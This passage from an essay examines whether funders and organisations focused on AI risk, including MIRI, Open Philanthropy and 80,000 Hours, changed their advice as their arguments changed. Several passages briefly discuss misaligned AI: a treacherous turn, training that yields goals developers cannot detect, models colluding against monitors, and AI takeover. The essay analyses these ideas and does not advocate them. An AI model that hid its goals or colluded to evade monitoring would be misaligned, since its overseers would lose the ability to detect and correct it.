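The most striking success of people who prioritised AI was predicting that it would become enormously important, perhaps quite soon, when most other people thought this far-fetched. That prediction has little to do with any of these changes. A journalist who went to an effective altruism conference in 2015 wrote afterwards that speculation about a technology that didn't exist was distracting the movement from the world's poorest people. In 2026 the journalist, who by then worked for a large funder of AI safety, called that judgement obviously wrong. The journalist had assumed that if AI mattered so much, computer scientists and financial institutions would already be preparing for it, and had since concluded that such institutions are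 worse at prediction than expected. A reader added that they had once found a forecast of AGI by 2047 ludicrously early and now suspected it was too late.

This forecast meets Lakatos's standard better than anything in the table, since rivals denied it and it came true. But it is only about how capable AI would become. The journalist added that the people they had met in 2015 disagreed about the dangers, both then and since. Founders of AI companies made the same forecast and concluded that they should build the technology. The forecast was also part of the classic argument from the start, so it can't show that the arguments that replaced the classic one were better.

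Sceptics' predictions can be checked too. Drexler argued that specialised systems might matter more than general ones, partly because it was then easier to train a program to play one Atari game well than to train one to play them all. Garfinkel thought this quite possible in 2020, but developers have since put most of their effort into general models. In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025), Louadi wrote that current models were still narrow, and that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness or a lethal misalignment that resists correction. Calling the models narrow was already hard to defend. He was right that the rest had not happened, but in the classic argument most of it happens shortly before the catastrophe, so its absence in 2025 is little evidence either way.

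Gary Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, quotes Casey Mock's claim that the forecasts of people who fear AI have been wrong "nearly without exception". That fits Yudkowsky's forecast that AI would leap almost instantly from the intelligence of a village idiot to that of Einstein. It doesn't fit the forecast that AI would soon matter a great deal, or Garfinkel's forecast, though he was hardly a doomer.

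### A prediction that would separate the two sides

A weakness of Christiano's argument is that it fits both frequent failures and a long quiet period, since he warned that people who are good at patching small failures may never see a frightening one. Someone who counts both as confirmation is repairing the theory in the way Lakatos criticised Marxists for doing.

The argument can still yield a forecast that could turn out to be wrong, because Christiano's central claim is about measurement. If he is right, developers should get steadily better at removing the kinds of misbehaviour they test for, while other kinds stay as common or become more serious. If Garriga-Alonso and other optimists are right, both should decline together, since better training would improve a system's conduct generally. Outside reviewers could check this by looking in each new model for faults that the developer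 had not been measuring. They would have to choose the faults in advance and keep them from the developer, because the forecast no longer covers a fault once the developer starts training against it.

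## Whether practical advice changed along with the reasons

The grants and career recommendations made by people who prioritise AI risk are a record of how they acted on their reasons. If those reasons guide them, new reasons should lead to new practical recommendations, even when the overall priority stays the same. Someone who fears that one system will suddenly escape human control shouldn't fund quite the same projects as someone who fears a dictator with obedient AI. But people who mainly want to keep working on AI can swap one reason for the other and carry on as before.

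In the 2020 discussion where Garfinkel and Max Daniel compared their memories of the field, another participant suggested talking less about what might have gone wrong in general and more about concrete matters, such as what the average effective altruist believed, how much money had gone to AI and how many people had moved their careers there. The participant wasn't sure that any of the funding or career decisions had been mistakes, but if some had, people could then examine how they came to make them. Garfinkel thought the community might have made roughly the right choices despite serious errors of reasoning, since hardly anyone was working on AI safety in 2017, but he said people should still be nervous if they had made the right decisions on the basis of badly mistaken views.

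People sometimes change their advice because of something unrelated to the argument, such as politicians starting to listen. They can also be right to keep the same advice, if the old and new arguments call for the same work. So a change of advice is only good evidence that reasons matter if the new reasons support the new advice.

### What each argument recommends

If one system may leap far ahead of everything before it, people can't learn much from its predecessors and have to do the hard work beforehand. MIRI followed this logic in its research on "highly reliable agent design," which sought a complete, principled account of how an ideal AI should reason and make decisions. Its researchers asked, for instance, how a system should assign probabilities to mathematical facts that it could work out in principle but not in the time available, and how it could reason reliably about another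 system with far more computing power, which it couldn't simulate. People who think this work can't be finished in time can instead try to stop everybody from building the dangerous system.

Gradual progress makes today's systems worth studying, because later ones will probably resemble them and people will survive the early failures. It also affects how much computing power and time a safety method can take. In an online discussion of what to do if AI improves slowly, one participant pointed out that a project with a long lead could use a slow method that needs a lot of computing power and still finish first. With many competitors, all of them have to adopt the method, and they might accept 1% more training time but probably not a hundred times the computing power and three more years of testing. The participant wanted safety methods to add little computing power or time in either case,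 so some of the advice stays the same.

The person who started that discussion had believed in a sudden jump for years, and said this belief had given them concrete ideas about what the community should do. Now that they were at least half persuaded otherwise, they had much less idea what it should do, as one would expect if their reasons guided their advice.

Misuse calls for other measures, such as better computer security, limits on who can use the most capable models, and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Structural risk calls for agreements between rival states, and for laws and oversight that stop any company or government from gaining too much power. The table also lists ways each kind of advice could do harm if one of the other arguments is right.

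| Argument | Advice it supports | How the advice could do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Classic argument | Theoretical research in advance, or a worldwide halt | Enforcing a halt could give a few governments great power |
| Prosaic alignment argument | Research on current models, and close study of early failures | The same research can make AI more capable sooner |
| Misuse risk | Security, and limits on access to powerful models | The few people who keep access gain power over everyone else |
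| Structural risk | Agreements between rivals, oversight, and wide access to AI | Wide access helps criminals and terrorists too |

### The main funder's early grants

Open Philanthropy, the main funder of this work, is now called Coefficient Giving. Its early overview, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, named both misuse and accidents and treated surprisingly rapid progress only as a possibility, so the funder never relied on the classic argument alone.

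Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, accepted much of MIRI's case in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017). He agreed that people would be unable to intervene once some systems became capable enough, and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic. But he doubted MIRI's proposed remedy. If MIRI's theory reached maturity and researchers did little other safety work, he gave it about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned systems. He lowered this to about 10% once he allowed for other research.

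Dewey couldn't find a case in which anyone had used a complete theoretical description of the kind MIRI sought to design or repair a real AI system. Most AI researchers, including some who cared about alignment, did not find the work promising. He also thought it would be better to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. He thought that if advanced AI came soon, it would probably resemble existing machine learning, and MIRI's theory would be less likely to apply. He expected that some failures in earlier systems would warn researchers if they were missing an important piece of theory, though he accepted that a treacherous turn would not give such a warning.

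Dewey's advice therefore followed from the newer picture of AI, in which systems improve by familiar methods and fail visibly along the way. MIRI had already begun to allow for this possibility. Its 2016 conference talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* presented a second research agenda, which assumed that future systems would look like more powerful versions of existing ones.

Nate Soares replied to Dewey that some small early design decisions are very hard to undo. In the early 1970s, the designers of the programming language C chose a way of marking where a piece of text ends that was still causing security holes decades later. Another reader worried that Christiano's approach, which Dewey preferred, looked better only because it had received perhaps a tenth as much public discussion. Christiano answered that his ideas were concrete enough for people to write code and criticise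 it, and that MIRI would eventually run into many of the same problems. The reader's worry resembles Garfinkel's that the newer arguments for AI risk had received little scrutiny.

Open Philanthropy's grants followed Dewey's judgement. *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026) lists some of the sums. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, about a tenth of what it gave Stuart Russell's new research centre at around the same time. In 2017 it gave $3.75 million to MIRI, almost $10 million to university groups and $30 million to OpenAI, which gave Karnofsky a board seat in return.

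Ngo thinks these choices were based more on prestige than on reasons. In his view, Dewey deferred to the taste of AI researchers who did not yet take the danger seriously. Dewey had considered something like this objection. He thought the outside reviewers had understood MIRI's papers, and he relied most on technical advisers who did take alignment seriously. But not all of those advisers were neutral. When Open Philanthropy announced the OpenAI grant, it disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Christiano and Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Ngo isn't neutral either, since he now does theoretical research of the kind that lost out, though he says he was fairly dismissive of it for his first five years in the field.

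The OpenAI grant is weak evidence about which argument the funder believed, because influence over a leading company would be useful whether AI improved suddenly or gradually. The small share for MIRI is better evidence, because Dewey explained it by what he expected AI systems to be like. He still wanted to fund some of MIRI's theory because he thought other funders would probably neglect it and it might matter more than it seemed. He called MIRI's size "approximately right".

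### MIRI's turn to policy

MIRI changed its own advice more drastically than any other organisation in this debate. Bourgon (2024), then its new chief executive, described the history in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. From 2013 MIRI concentrated on theory. Between 2017 and 2020 it put most of its effort into a new programme that needed much more engineering. Soares said at the end of 2020 that this programme had "largely failed". In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its main work, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

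Bourgon gave two reasons. MIRI's leaders had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and the public and politicians had taken the danger more seriously than those leaders expected. An article by Yudkowsky had been the most-read page on *Time* magazine's website for a week, and a leading US senator had opened a forum by asking the participants, including Bourgon, how likely they thought doomsday was. Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely than any other plan.

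Neither reason is a new argument that AI is dangerous. MIRI changed its advice because it changed its mind about which remedies could work, and it had earlier drawn very different advice from much the same fears. In a comment on Ngo's essay, Wei Dai recalled that around 2013 MIRI still planned to have a small team build a safe, self-improving AI itself. When Ngo asked for evidence that the plan had lasted until 2016, Dai relied partly on what a former employee had told him. Even so, the classic argument doesn't settle whether to build the AI first, study the theory or stop everyone from building it, so a change in advice doesn't mean the reasons changed.

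At least one MIRI staff member disagreed with the turn to policy. This person thought that MIRI was best at research, and that stronger technical evidence for government scientists and decision-makers in AI companies would do more than philosophical arguments for the public.

MIRI's accounts suggest that its spending mostly held up while its work changed. According to MIRI (2025), it spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024 and about $7.1 million in 2025. For 2026 it planned to spend around $8 million, including $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, which is now largely governance work. Technical alignment research had become a small part of what it did. When MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, it didn't know how many past donors would support the new work. It raised just over $1.8 million of its $6 million target. Some donors may have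 given because of the old advice and stopped when it changed, but the fundraiser may also have fallen short for other reasons.

### What 80,000 Hours told people to do

MIRI exists to work on AI, so it could hardly have moved to another cause, but 80,000 Hours could have. It had changed its top cause before. Its co-founder Benjamin Todd writes in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* that it first focused on global health.

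80,000 Hours has ranked AI at the top of its list of pressing problems since 2016. Its *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016) mentioned both accidents and misuse, and put total funding for research on AI risk at well under $10 million a year. But in *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025), it acknowledged that its main article on AI had mostly been about systems whose goals conflict with human goals. That year it added a separate article on AI-enabled power grabs, in which a small group uses AI to seize control, and placed the problem near the top of its list. It thought an extra person might do even more good there than on AI takeover, because so few people were working on power grabs.

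This change fits the newer reasons, but it came six years after Adamczewski and Ngo described them. Ngo's 2019 list already included misuse by a totalitarian state. 80,000 Hours had discussed a similar risk, which it called stable totalitarianism, but only as an emerging concern.

Careers have changed even more slowly. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number of people working on alignment and control at around 1,000, and the number working on many of the other risks from AI at only tens each. So most of the people in these estimates still work on the danger at the centre of the classic argument. Some of the imbalance is reasonable, since alignment research began earlier and people need time to train. In a comment on the forum post *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, a Coefficient Giving staff member offered to help pay for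 career changes into work on concentrated power. The commenter thought the risk was at least as great as that of AI takeover and hoped ten times as many people would be working on it by 2027, but expected the first fifty to have a rough time because the problem was still so poorly defined.

80,000 Hours has also changed its advice because of how companies behaved. Koehler (2024) wrote in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* that events since June 2023 had made the organisation more worried about recommending such jobs. It still thought some people should take them, depending on the role and the company.

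80,000 Hours made its largest change in April 2025, when it announced that it would do little or no new research on careers unrelated to AGI, largely because AGI might come much sooner than most of its staff had expected five years before. The announcement originally referred to AGI by 2030. After January 2026, 80,000 Hours changed this to "within the next decade" and said it now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, but it kept its focus on AI. A delay of a few years is probably too small to reverse such a decision, but it raises the question of what would be large enough. A forum reader, untanglerfish, had asked the organisation to commit in advance to returning to its broader work if, for example, AI investment fell below a stated sum or models failed to reach a stated benchmark by 2030. 80,000 Hours had said that it planned to identify warning signs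 that its strategy was wrong, but its announcement gave no threshold.

| Year | Change in advice | Main reason given | Did it follow from the shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | MIRI adds research based on machine learning | Advanced AI will probably resemble present systems | Yes |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy gives MIRI under a tenth of its AI safety money | MIRI's theory probably won't apply to real systems | Partly |
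| 2023 | MIRI puts policy and publicity ahead of research | Alignment research is too slow, and politicians are listening | No |
| 2024 | 80,000 Hours becomes more cautious about jobs at AI companies | Events of the previous year | No |
| 2025 | 80,000 Hours moves AI-enabled power grabs near the top of its list | More dangers have come into view as AI has advanced | Yes |
| 2025 | 80,000 Hours largely stops new work on other causes | AGI may come sooner than expected | No |

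80,000 Hours ranks AI first because it believes that AGI will be transformative and could come very soon, that preventing catastrophes matters most, that future generations count, and that it is worth working on problems where success is very uncertain. If it rejected all of these beliefs, it would move factory farming and global health up the list. None of the four is about how AI would cause a catastrophe, so refuting the argument about a sudden jump, or the one about misaligned goals, would leave them all intact. The particular arguments seem to determine which AI dangers the organisation lists, while its broader beliefs about AI's importance keep AI in first place.

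### Measures that work against each other

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the race to superintelligence everywhere. Yudkowsky's minimum is an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, enforced by an international agreement. If governments won't agree to that, MIRI wants them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down dangerous projects later. Yudkowsky and Soares also think people should make themselves more intelligent before they try to align a superintelligence. They still want one to be built eventually, and MIRI says never building one would be an enormous tragedy.

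In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's governance team propose a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in AI but let people go on using current systems. They justify it by the dangers of misaligned AI, political instability between states, and misuse. Because the treaty is one measure against three dangers, it calls for the comparison Lewis recommended. Such a halt would probably reduce all three, but someone worried mainly about misuse might find less demanding measures, such as screening DNA orders, that don't require every major power to agree.

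In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak (2026), a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, describes several ways AI could go badly and notes that a remedy for one can make another worse. People who fear misuse want to restrict access to powerful models, while those who fear concentrated power want to widen it. Barak worries most about a future in which either AI or a small unelected group is in control, so he objects to limiting advanced AI to "the blessed few", but he accepts restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks.

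In one of his scenarios, a restriction meant to prevent a catastrophe helps to cause one. People blame AI for job losses, and terrorists then use it in an attack of moderate size. The American government panics and withdraws new models from the public, so only AI companies and the security services can use the best systems. China starts its own secret programme, each side fears the other, and one of them strikes first while it believes it is ahead.

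Barak and MIRI give different advice because they believe different things about AI systems. Barak thinks that today's models fail by misreading a task or pursuing it too eagerly, and don't secretly work towards unrelated goals. If so, one model can monitor another without the two conspiring, and companies can go on releasing models and learning from the results. He admits that this might change as models improve, but expects warning signs. MIRI's leaders expect training to produce goals that developers can't detect, so they think such monitoring offers little safety. Barak works for a company that sells access to AI, although he writes that the views are his own.

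They agree on some things. Barak thinks a pause that other countries can verify should be among the options, mainly because safety research might catch up. He worries that intrusive checks could concentrate power, and that a pause could protect the leading companies, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty protected the states that already had nuclear weapons. He also warns that if companies stop developing models but keep selling them, they may compete harder for customers before development restarts. MIRI's draft would create that situation, though companies would have less reason to prepare for the end of a halt that lasted decades. Barak was pleasantly surprised that a plan by the AI Futures Project called for open research and wide access, so slowing AI need not mean giving a few people control of it.

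Ngo sees the same conflict in whether to ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A ban would hinder terrorists, but it might also strengthen companies and governments that want to use AI to concentrate power. Ngo worries more about the concentration of power, but claims only that a ban isn't reliably good. One reader objected that open models lack safeguards, so terrorists could use them for hacking or to make biological weapons.

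Even the value of alignment research is disputed. In the second part of *What just happened?*, Ngo argues that researchers who worked on current models played a major role in making AI more capable, contrary to their aims. A reader of his first essay replied that making AI more capable was easier than aligning it, and that drawing attention to AGI was bound to lead some people to race for it, so perhaps nobody had a much better option. If Ngo is right, the research that most clearly follows from the prosaic argument brings the danger in the classic argument closer. Ngo also distrusts the kind of remedy MIRI favors. A reply called *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes him listing strategies he thinks repeat past mistakes, including trying to convince the American government to take AGI much more seriously. MIRI counts its more productive conversations with members of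 Congress as a success.

### Whether this is still one priority

The record supports two readings. The favourable one is that the reasons shaped the advice, since people who expected different kinds of AI funded different research, and people who feared different disasters now oppose each other's policies. The other is that the money and careers stayed within AI, and in some cases increased, even as the arguments changed. The grants Ngo lists total about $6.5 million for 2015 and 2016, and about $44 million for 2017, roughly when Garfinkel and Daniel remember people moving away from the classic argument.

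An increase from such a small base is easy to justify, even for someone who has cut their estimate of the risk as far as Garfinkel did. By 2025 the field was larger, but progress in AI had given 80,000 Hours a better reason to narrow its work, so its decision is poor evidence that it ignored the arguments. But I can find no case in this record where one of these organisations moved money or people out of AI because an argument had failed. The shift in arguments changed only what people did about AI.

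Staying within AI also means less when the people who stay disagree about what to do. Suppose two people each put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 8%. One mostly fears misuse by terrorists, and the other mostly fears that a small group will seize power. A government proposes to limit the best models to a few approved companies, which would halve the risk of misuse but raise the risk of a seizure of power by 50%.

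| | Risk from misuse | Risk of a seizure of power | Total now | Total with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 6% | 2% | 8% | 6% |
| Second person | 2% | 6% | 8% | 10% |

Both people call AI a top priority, but the one in the first row should campaign for the limit and the one in the second should campaign against it. If they give equally to "AI risk", their donations could cancel out. Someone who moves from the first row to the second should change sides on the limit, even though their priority and confidence stay the same. If they keep supporting it, they aren't acting on their reasons, and a survey of priorities wouldn't show this.

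Some measures may help with most of the dangers. Barak favors better technical safety, because governments need trustworthy AI for oversight as much as companies need it to prevent accidents. The article on concentrated power suggests requiring openness about who is using which AI capabilities and how much computing power they have. People who agree on measures like these agree on more than which subject matters, although Ngo's complaint about alignment research applies to the measure Barak favors. For other measures, adding up the dangers exaggerates the case for any particular project. The first person can't claim that the limit addresses an 8% risk, because it removes three percentage points of risk and adds one.
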